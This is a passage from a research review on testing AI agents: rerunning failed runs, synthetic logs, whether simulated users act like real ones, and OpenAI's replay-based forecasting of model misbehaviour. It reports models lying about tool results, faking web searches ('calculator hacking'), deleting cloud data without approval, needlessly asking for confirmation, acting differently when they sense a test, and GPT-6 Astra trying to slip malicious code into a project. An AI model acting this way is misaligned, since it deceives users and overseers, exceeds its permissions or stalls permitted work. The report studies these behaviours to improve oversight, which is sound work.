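Luan and colleagues built a tool for such reruns. It restarts the agents but supplies the recorded model answers and tool results up to the chosen point, after checking that each request matches the original. From there, the agents run normally. These reruns reproduced the original failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% when the agents started the task from scratch. The difference was larger when the tool could restore more of the run, at about 26 percentage points for runs with at least nine recorded events before the chosen point.

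Some variation remained even though the researchers had turned off the models' random choice of words. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the rerun. A language model judged whether each failure matched the original, and it sometimes missed a match. A manual check of 72 of its judgments found five missed matches and three unclear cases.

A successful rerun from scratch is weak evidence of a repair. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. With so much variation, some failed runs will succeed on a second attempt without any repair. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over a ten-year period. A rerun gave the accepted answer of 30%, but the agents still lacked the weather records and, according to their output, had relied on general patterns.

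The researchers then compared several ways to repair the 536 failures.

| Repair method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from scratch | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again with criticism from another agent | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Rerun from a random point | 1 | 3.7% |
| Rerun from a suspicious point, with an instruction about the suspected fault | 1 | 20.2% |

The last method was much better than rerunning from a random point, so the improvement didn't come only from giving the agents another chance. But it combined a better starting point with a specific instruction, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Dubey found a similar advantage in a different system, where returning flagged runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for ordinary resampling.

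### Detectors trained on synthetic logs

A tester who has confirmed only a few real failures may want synthetic examples to train a detector. Computer security researchers also have few labelled examples, because real attacks are rare and labelling them is slow. In 2026 Microsoft described a way to generate attack logs from a written description of an attacker's methods and actions.

Microsoft's simplest method for generating synthetic attack logs uses carefully written prompts. A more elaborate method uses three agents to generate the logs, criticise them and suggest improvements. Microsoft also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing entries close to those in real attack logs, but found that this would need a substantial amount of labelled data.

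Microsoft scored the prompts and the three-agent system by recall, the share of entries in a recorded attack that also appeared in the synthetic version. A judge model accepted approximate matches on details such as the name of the program and the command it ran. The three-agent system had much higher recall than prompts alone. Recall doesn't fall when a generator adds entries that no real attack would produce. Microsoft says the synthetic logs differed noticeably from real ones in details such as file paths, which limits their use for testing detectors. It reports no test of a detector trained on synthetic logs and applied to real ones.

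In *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection*, Khanal and Narayan (2026) used real logs from two supercomputers, a data-processing system and a cloud platform. Language-model agents inferred a state machine from each set of logs, then generated new runs that followed its permitted transitions but included rare ones more often. Khanal and Narayan trained a detector on the real and synthetic logs together and tested it only on real logs that were not in its training data.

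| Measure on real logs | Trained on real logs only | Trained on real and synthetic logs |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, all anomalies | 0.612 | 0.742 |
| Average precision, rare events | 0.331 | 0.511 |
| False-alarm rate when catching 95% of anomalies | 13.8% | 8.7% |

Average precision summarises the detector's precision at different levels of recall, and a perfect detector would score 1. Most of the gain on rare events depended on the state machine. Without it, the score was 0.341, barely better than with no synthetic logs. With the state machine but without the extra rare moves, the score was 0.421.

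These are useful gains, but a false-alarm rate of 8.7% would still produce about 87,000 false alarms in a million harmless logs. "Rare" here describes a run that uses infrequent moves or states, not one with a probability of one in a million. The generator can make a rare move more common only if the move appears in the original logs, so it can't supply examples of a failure missing from them.

Khanal and Narayan also trained a classifier to distinguish synthetic runs from real ones, and it did no better than guessing. This suggests that ordinary behaviour in the synthetic runs was realistic. But the generator is designed to produce rare moves more often than they occur in real runs, so the classifier was probably insensitive to them. The logs also came from conventional software, which writes its messages from fixed templates. Agents can express the same dropped condition in thousands of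 ways, so inferring a reliable state machine from their conversations would probably be much harder.

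## Do simulated people behave like real people?

Deployed agents deal with people who get bored, change their minds and forget their order numbers. If simulated customers never do these things, some failures will not appear in the logs.

A simulation can resemble people in one respect and differ in another, so researchers need to keep four tests apart.

| Test | Question for the refund shop |
|---|---|
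| Individual answers | Does a simulated copy of one customer reply as that customer would? |
| Spread across a population | Do 1,000 simulated customers differ from one another as much as 1,000 real ones? |
| Interaction over time | Does the conversation develop as a real one would, for instance after the agent makes a mistake? |
| Response to a change | If the shop shortens its return period, do simulated customers react as real ones would? |

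### Copies of individual people

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular person, built from data about them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 studies that put the same questions to people and to their twins. Two of its measures are accuracy, which is

1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (range of the scale),

and correlation, which shows whether people who give high answers also have twins that give high answers.

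Accuracy alone can make a digital twin look better than it is. If half of a group answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answers 5, a model that answers 4 for everybody is always off by one point out of a possible six. Its accuracy is 83%, even though it can't tell any two people apart.

A shop that tests its agents needs a set of simulated customers that includes the difficult ones. It rarely needs a copy of a particular customer, and simulating individuals accurately doesn't guarantee that the set will include difficult customers.

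### Equal averages, different failures

In an invented example, Intake loses track of the early part of a conversation once a customer has written ten messages, and from then on it omits the condition on the refund. The table shows how many messages 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated customers write.

| Messages written | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 890 | 800 |
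| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong payments | 10 | 0 |

Both groups write two messages on average, but only the real customers trigger the failure.

Survey research shows that comparing averages can miss differences between simulated and real people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares two well-known results. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of thousands of real survey respondents, and its answers reproduced many of the links between background, attitudes and voting. Bisbee and colleagues later compared ChatGPT's answers with those in a long-running American election survey. The average opinions were close, but the simulated answers varied much less than the real ones, and statistical analyses of them sometimes led to the opposite conclusions. The same prompt also produced different distributions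 of answers at different times.

A guessing game gives a similar result. Each player names a number and tries to hit two-thirds of the group's average. GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66), but it chose the less popular numbers far less often than people did.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tests the two properties separately on laboratory experiments in operations management. It checks whether simulated data lead to the same conclusions as human data, then measures the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers, which is the average amount the answers in one set would have to change to match the other set. Because the answers of two groups of people never match exactly, the study compares this distance with the distance between human groups in the same experiment.

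This is a sensible measure of ordinary behaviour, but it can miss rare customers. In the invented example, the distance between real and simulated customers is only 0.18 messages. Two random groups of 100 real customers would differ by more than that over a quarter of the time, so the simulation could pass even though none of its customers trigger the failure.

### The average persona

Wu and colleagues use the term "average persona" to describe how language models tend to give typical answers whatever character they are playing. They attribute this to training, because learning to predict text rewards common expressions and suppresses unusual ones. Later training can narrow a model's behaviour further. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that instruction tuning and training on human preferences both reduce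 variety. It adds that safety training can make simulated people too agreeable and too reluctant to argue.

A modest loss of variety has little effect on common behaviour but a large effect on rare behaviour. For example, if impatience follows a bell curve among real customers, and simulated customers have the same average but a 20% smaller spread, extremely impatient customers will be much rarer in the simulation than in reality.

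| Impatience, in real standard deviations above average | Real customers | Simulated customers | How many times rarer in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 9 | 1.5 |
| At least 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 3.5 million | 110 |

A researcher who looked at moderately impatient customers would find the simulated customers slightly too calm. But if only the most impatient customers trigger a failure, the simulation would underestimate the failure's frequency by a factor of about 110.

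### Real customers and simulated customers

Two studies from 2026 tested simulated users by replacing them with people. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service requests while a language model plays the customer.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to act as customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the older models in the study.

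| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Many simulated customers gave their names, e-mail addresses and order numbers up front, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. When the conversation went badly, simulated customers tended to politely try another approach, while people were more likely to complain. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent, which succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with them and 63.6% with people.

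The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for their role. One model sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A lower success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a simulation is more realistic, because the agent can fail when the simulated customer makes mistakes a real customer would not.

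To summarise the comparison, the researchers averaged six scores for behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Most of the behavioural measures compare two rates:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the rates)

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5. Even a perfect behavioural score would not show that simulated customers differ from one another as much as real ones do. A simulation in which every customer was polite in exactly 15.3% of messages would score 100 for politeness, even though no customer was always rude.

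Simulated users were also lenient when they rated the agent. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. A tester who relies on such ratings to find unhappy customers could miss many of them.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared different groups of users. The researchers recruited nine groups, defined by age, dialect and country, in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%.

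With American participants, the agent's average success rate was 45.2%, which seems close to the simulated average, but the rates at individual difficulty levels differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues selected these tasks because the agent had failed them five times out of five in simulation, and an agent with a 20% chance of success will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. Even so, the simulated failure rates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so a tester can't correct them by multiplying them all by the same safety factor.

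A single simulated success rate also does not show differences among people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, although the second group had only 22 people that age. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

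For a search through logs, the kinds of failure matter more than the success rate. The agent took an unnecessary action in 5.6% of conversations with simulated users, compared with 7.6% to 13.3% across the human groups. Unnecessary actions include mistakes such as sending money to the wrong place. The agent failed to give the customer the right information more often with simulated users (31.4%) than with people (12.2% to 23.6%).

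The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with humans. Conversations with humans usually failed because the user misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. A developer who read only the simulated logs would work on the agent's execution and might never teach it to check what a confused customer wants.

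Participants in both studies were acting out instructions and had none of their own money at stake. Real customers may be angrier, more persistent or more careless than these volunteers, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than either study measured.

### Reactions to a change

Developers often want to know what would happen if they changed something, such as a refund rule. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) summarises large replication projects in which simulated and human participants responded to experimental treatments in very similar ways, as well as other studies in which the simulated effects were the wrong size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced several patterns in how people revise their beliefs, but concluded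 that researchers still need human data to estimate how large an effect is. A simulation might therefore correctly predict that a shorter return period will bring more complaints without showing how many more staff the shop will need.

Models can also miss changes in meaning and react to changes in formatting. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Schröder and colleagues slightly reworded moral dilemmas, changing their meaning. People changed their judgements, but the models gave nearly the same ratings. The paper also describes other work in which small changes to a prompt's format, which human participants would never see, greatly altered how well simulated answers matched human ones.

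### How far claims can go

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a prompt's format can affect behavior once agents interact. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The prompt described each agent as a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. One version gave this description as a paragraph, and another gave it as a bulleted list with the same meaning. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

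| Model | Difference in cooperation rate between persona formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 percentage points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 percentage points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 percentage point |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated much less when the description was a list. Changing how the prompt presented the game's history usually shifted cooperation by less than ten points. Nobody could have predicted which choice would matter, or for which model.

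Results like these may help explain contradictions in earlier research. Wu and colleagues cite one study in which language models kept cooperating with partners who often betrayed them, and another in which models never forgave a single betrayal. The studies used different models and prompts, either of which could account for the difference.

Ye and colleagues ask researchers to run robustness audits, varying such choices and reporting which findings still hold. They want the strictest audits for claims about policy and lighter ones for exploratory work. They also distinguish changes that real people would experience from changes that affect only presentation. In their simulated social network of 100 agents, increasing the number of recommended posts from five to ten raised the weighted share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%. This increase may be a real effect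 of the feed, whereas the effect of bullet points must be an artefact.

An audit can expose unreliable results, but it can't show that a result matches how people behave. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 cooperated at nearly the same rate in both formats, but people might cooperate at a very different rate.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential simulation studies from 2023 to 2025 to see whether researchers check that simulated people vary as much as real people do. Fourteen studies compared their results with some evidence about human behaviour. All 14 checked averages, and nine also checked the spread. Seven of those nine found less variety than among real people. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions whose answers depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both the average and the spread. The review covered prominent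 papers, so it doesn't show how often less prominent studies make these checks.

Twenty of the 21 studies had tested whether their results were sensitive to at least some of their own design choices, but nine of them varied only one kind of choice. For example, a study of cooperation that varied only the format of its agents' memories could have missed the large effect of persona format.

Wu and colleagues would allow claims about broad patterns in a group when the simulated people show little variety but their averages are right. They advise caution about exact proportions and the paths of individual agents. The rate of a rare failure is an exact proportion and often depends on what a few individuals do, so it falls outside the claims they consider safe.

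Taillandier and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and describe a "micro-to-macro validity gap". Flaws in a language model cause flaws in an agent's behaviour, which spread as agents interact until the whole simulated society behaves in a plausible but unfounded way. The errors can grow, as when one agent's false statement enters other agents' memories. They can also reduce the differences between agents until they all agree, which is harder to notice because repeated runs give the same wrong answer and so look reliable.

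To track it, they propose an index of homogenisation:

1 − (variance of the agents' views now) / (variance at the start)

If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. The paper also suggests replacing the talking agents with programs that never interact and choose at random with the same frequencies as the agents. If the population-level result stays the same, the conversations probably didn't cause it. This would help check claims that a failure needs several agents. The paper doesn't apply these measures, so it gives no estimate of how large the gap usually is.

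### The case for unrealistic simulations

A simulation can teach researchers something without reproducing a society. In Schelling's classic model of segregation, simple rules about neighbours produce divided towns, though the model doesn't copy any real town. Wu and colleagues regard explaining patterns and generating hypotheses as the main purpose of social simulation. Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues similarly recommend their simulated social network in *SandboxSocial* for building intuitions and finding situations that deserve further study, and warn against expecting it to match the world perfectly.

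The case for using simulated people is particularly strong when the goal is to find failures in agents, because one example is enough if it could happen in reality. If a simulated customer writes 12 messages and the Intake agent then drops the condition, the shop can fix Intake without knowing how many real customers write that much.

Even for exploratory work, Ye and colleagues want researchers to show that a finding doesn't depend on one prompt, model or random seed. Taillandier and colleagues accept exploratory work if it meets similar conditions, but they think current methods don't support precise numerical predictions from unconstrained language models.

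### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to base personas on real people, using interviews, surveys or their writing. SandboxSocial builds its characters from Reddit posts. *MatrAIx* (2026) offers about a million personas, of which 599,847 come from human records. Human and model judges assessed how well these personas had been extracted from the records. They were checking only the descriptions, and a model given an accurate description can still behave unrealistically.

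*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that richer histories can improve predictions about particular people. But Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that fixed descriptions have a limit that no amount of detail can remove. They find that one person's behaviour varies more between situations than people vary from one another. For example, a customer who is patient about a late book may be furious about a late wedding dress. Under two assumptions, Harry and Feng prove that fixed personas can't reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that is specific to that population and its circumstances.

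*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) explains why improving the personas may not be enough. It writes the probability of a behaviour y in situation s as

p(y | s) = Σ p(u) Σ p(x | u) p(y | s, x, u),

where the sums run over individuals u and profiles x. The three terms are the mix of people, the profile that describes each person, and what someone with that profile does in the situation. Real records can improve the first two, but the language model still supplies the third.

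Calibration adjusts simulated results to match a smaller set of human results. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, calibration can reduce the number of human participants a study needs, but only if the simulated answers help predict the human ones. A correction that works for one population may fail for another.

Testers can also adjust the prompt, with mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues told simulated users to be less polite, which reduced the mismatch for some groups that the simulation had represented worst. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on everything they had learned about real customers and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated users' habits became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with real people.

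Using several models to simulate users gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. But agreement between models is weak evidence of realism when they share faults. All 31 models in the larger study fell well short of the human score.

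Asking a model for more variety doesn't work well either. *Persona Generators* (2026) found that asking for "diverse personas" mostly produced personas clustered around stereotypes. Taillandier and colleagues cite work in which stronger prompts turned characters into caricatures. *Persona Generators* instead develops a program designed to cover the whole range of possible attitudes, including rare combinations, and reports that this doesn't make the personas less realistic. Covering that range is probably a better aim for finding failures than matching the typical customer.

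The most direct check is to improve the simulator with one set of human conversations and test it on a held-out set with different people and tasks, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. To save money, they suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the same agent still performs best. A held-out set can reveal that a simulator has merely learned the quirks of the people used to tune it, but it can only test behaviour that appears in the set.

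### Why ordinary behaviour can't validate the tail

In the example of the long-winded customers, a tester might notice that the simulated customers vary too little and adjust them until their variance also matches that of real customers.

| Messages written | Real customers | Adjusted simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 890 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 400 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |
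| Variance | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Wrong payments | 10 | 0 |

The average and variance now match exactly, but the simulation still produces no wrong payments. Comparing the full distributions would reveal the problem, because one real customer in 100 writes 12 messages. If such customers were rarer, the human sample probably wouldn't include any, and this comparison would miss the problem too.

If one customer in 1,000 has a habit that triggers a failure, there is a 64% chance that none of the 451 people in Zhou and colleagues' study has it. For a habit found in one customer in 100,000, the chance is 99.5%, yet a platform with two million customers a day would serve about 20 people with that habit. Traffic researchers could tune their simulator to years of police crash reports, but few companies have a comparable record of their most unusual customers.

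Better coverage can help testers find the failure, but it doesn't show how common the failure is. *Persona Generators* points out that once a simulated population covers every kind of person, researchers can resample it to match any real mix. Like importance sampling, this resampling requires the true frequency of each kind of person, including the rare ones. The refund shop would have to use its own records to find what share of its customers write 12 messages.

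## Replaying real conversations to forecast failures after release

A company that already runs an agent can use its logs to count how many customers write 12 messages. Before it switches the agent to a new model, it can also replay real conversations from those logs to see how the new model would have replied. The customers' messages come from real people, unlike those in a full simulation, but these people can't react to the new model's reply.

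OpenAI calls replaying real conversations to forecast failures after release "deployment simulation." Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on the company's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Most of their tests used ChatGPT conversations between one person and one model, so the results apply only indirectly to groups of agents.

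### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps the conversation up to and including each message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer wasn't tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for a judge model, which labels the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour.
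5. After release, the same judge labels real replies from the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

Suppose the refund shop replays 100,000 of Intake's messages with a new model, and the judge finds a dropped condition in 12 of them. If the judge finds 30 in 100,000 real messages after release, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5. The judge's instructions have to stay the same, because a developer who could redefine a dropped condition after release could make almost any forecast look right.

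However, using the same judge before and after release can hide its mistakes. If it wrongly flags ten harmless replies in 100,000, it will probably do so both times, and the two rates will agree even if there are no real failures. Half of the behaviours in OpenAI's trial had measured rates below 20 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, so a small false-alarm rate could account for many of the flagged replies.

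The trial used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven of the categories covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the others covered misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool returned. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, business accounts, and the API, which other companies use to build agents. The sample therefore omits much of the use that matters most for multi-agent systems.

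### How accurate the forecasts were

GPT-5.4 was the main test, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
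| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 over all the releases studied. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low.

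When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got seven right (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the test's prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the existing test in seven. Across all 27 cases, including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

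Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have one. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

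The researchers had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat this simple forecast. To compare the two, they scored each forecast rate p against the K cases found in N real replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true, so lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The average depended mostly on three behaviours that were common or badly forecast. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, but its worse score on fabricated facts slightly more than cancelled that gain, and it also did worse on calculator hacking.

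The simulation had a smaller error than the simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. Developers care most about large changes, but they don't know in advance which categories will change.

Williams and colleagues also revised the forecasts and corrected errors in the comparison. Each p-value below is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the alternative.

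| Version | Better than repeating old rates | p | Better than existing test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| After changes to the simulation | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections to the comparison | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The researchers made the second set of forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. They made the final corrections after looking, and say the last row should not count as confirmation. Only the first row tests forecasts made entirely before release, and neither of its results is statistically significant.

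### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / second replay) × (second replay / forecast)

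The first factor is the environment error, since the model and the conversations are the same and only the surroundings differ. The second is the input error, which comes from the change in conversations. If the forecast is 10, the second replay gives 12 and the real rate is 30, the environment error is 30/12 = 2.5, the input error is 12/10 = 1.2, and the total error is their product, 3. The two errors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

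For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's software. They have since fixed this.

This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will do. But the split comes from one release, and the researchers warn that it doesn't show how well the method would work for a model with major new abilities. Even with the same model, rates often varied more from week to week than between neighbouring models, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions during the period may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest using the most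 recent conversations.

A developer can measure the environment error before release by using the old model to replay its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes such a check on GPT-5.5, with median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

The card then compares the new model's replay with the old model's, so that a bias affecting both equally cancels out. If the replay misses half of all failures, a true rise from 20 to 30 appears as a rise from 10 to 15, which is still 50%. But if the new model uses the browser more often, a poor imitation of the browser will distort its results more, and the bias will not fully cancel out.

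### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classes the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
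| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in others |
| Model reasons about how it is graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The detector was a separate instance of GPT-5.2 that classified each whole record as coming from a test or from real use. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

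The similar rates suggest that replaying a chat adds few signs that the model is being tested. But the detector never had to choose between a replay and its original, so a model might still be able to tell them apart. Long tasks with tools also give a model more to notice, because a simulated file or web page can contradict an earlier one.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to get malicious code accepted into a simulated software project. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, the institute cautioned that Astra might not do the same in a real setting, because it often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. But the institute also noted that other companies' models had acted outside their instructions after wrongly describing parts of real environments as simulated.

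### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent's next reply may include dozens of tool calls. The files and services it used months ago have usually changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the imitating model four aids:

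- the original record, so that an identical call could get the same result, including any error or timeout
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which commands could actually run
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A discriminator model running on GPT-5.4 then received the same opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

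The result depends partly on the discriminator. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, as both the tested model and the discriminator, the simulated ending won only 42% of the time. A simulated message can also be plausible but false. If a simulated warehouse reports that a kettle hasn't arrived when it has, the message looks normal, but the agents may make a mistake they wouldn't make in reality, or avoid one they would.

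A comparison of failure rates is therefore more informative. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the error bars of the real rates. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it found increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. Some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably reduced the input error. A developer can replay such tasks only if its staff already use the new model.

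In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares the two models under the same simulated conditions, but doesn't check the forecast for either model against real use.

### Replays with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private logs, so OpenAI tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations with each of three newer models.

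Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

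*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Given the old conversations, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often as it had in real use, even though the behaviour first appeared with that model. A replay can therefore reveal a new fault even when the logs contain no example of it.

Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times larger for six categories of behaviour connected with tools and long tasks than for the rest. A few extreme errors may account for much of this, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two averages can't have been calculated in the same way. Still, about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so WildChat is clearly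 a poor source for testing agents.

They also replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For 11 of the models, the ranking nearly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-risk situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conversations may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on everyday faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

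### Checks by outsiders

OpenAI designed the method, ran it on its own models, supplied the judges and measured the outcomes. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested the forecasts, and outsiders would need its logs to repeat the main forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the results but cites no outside test or criticism.

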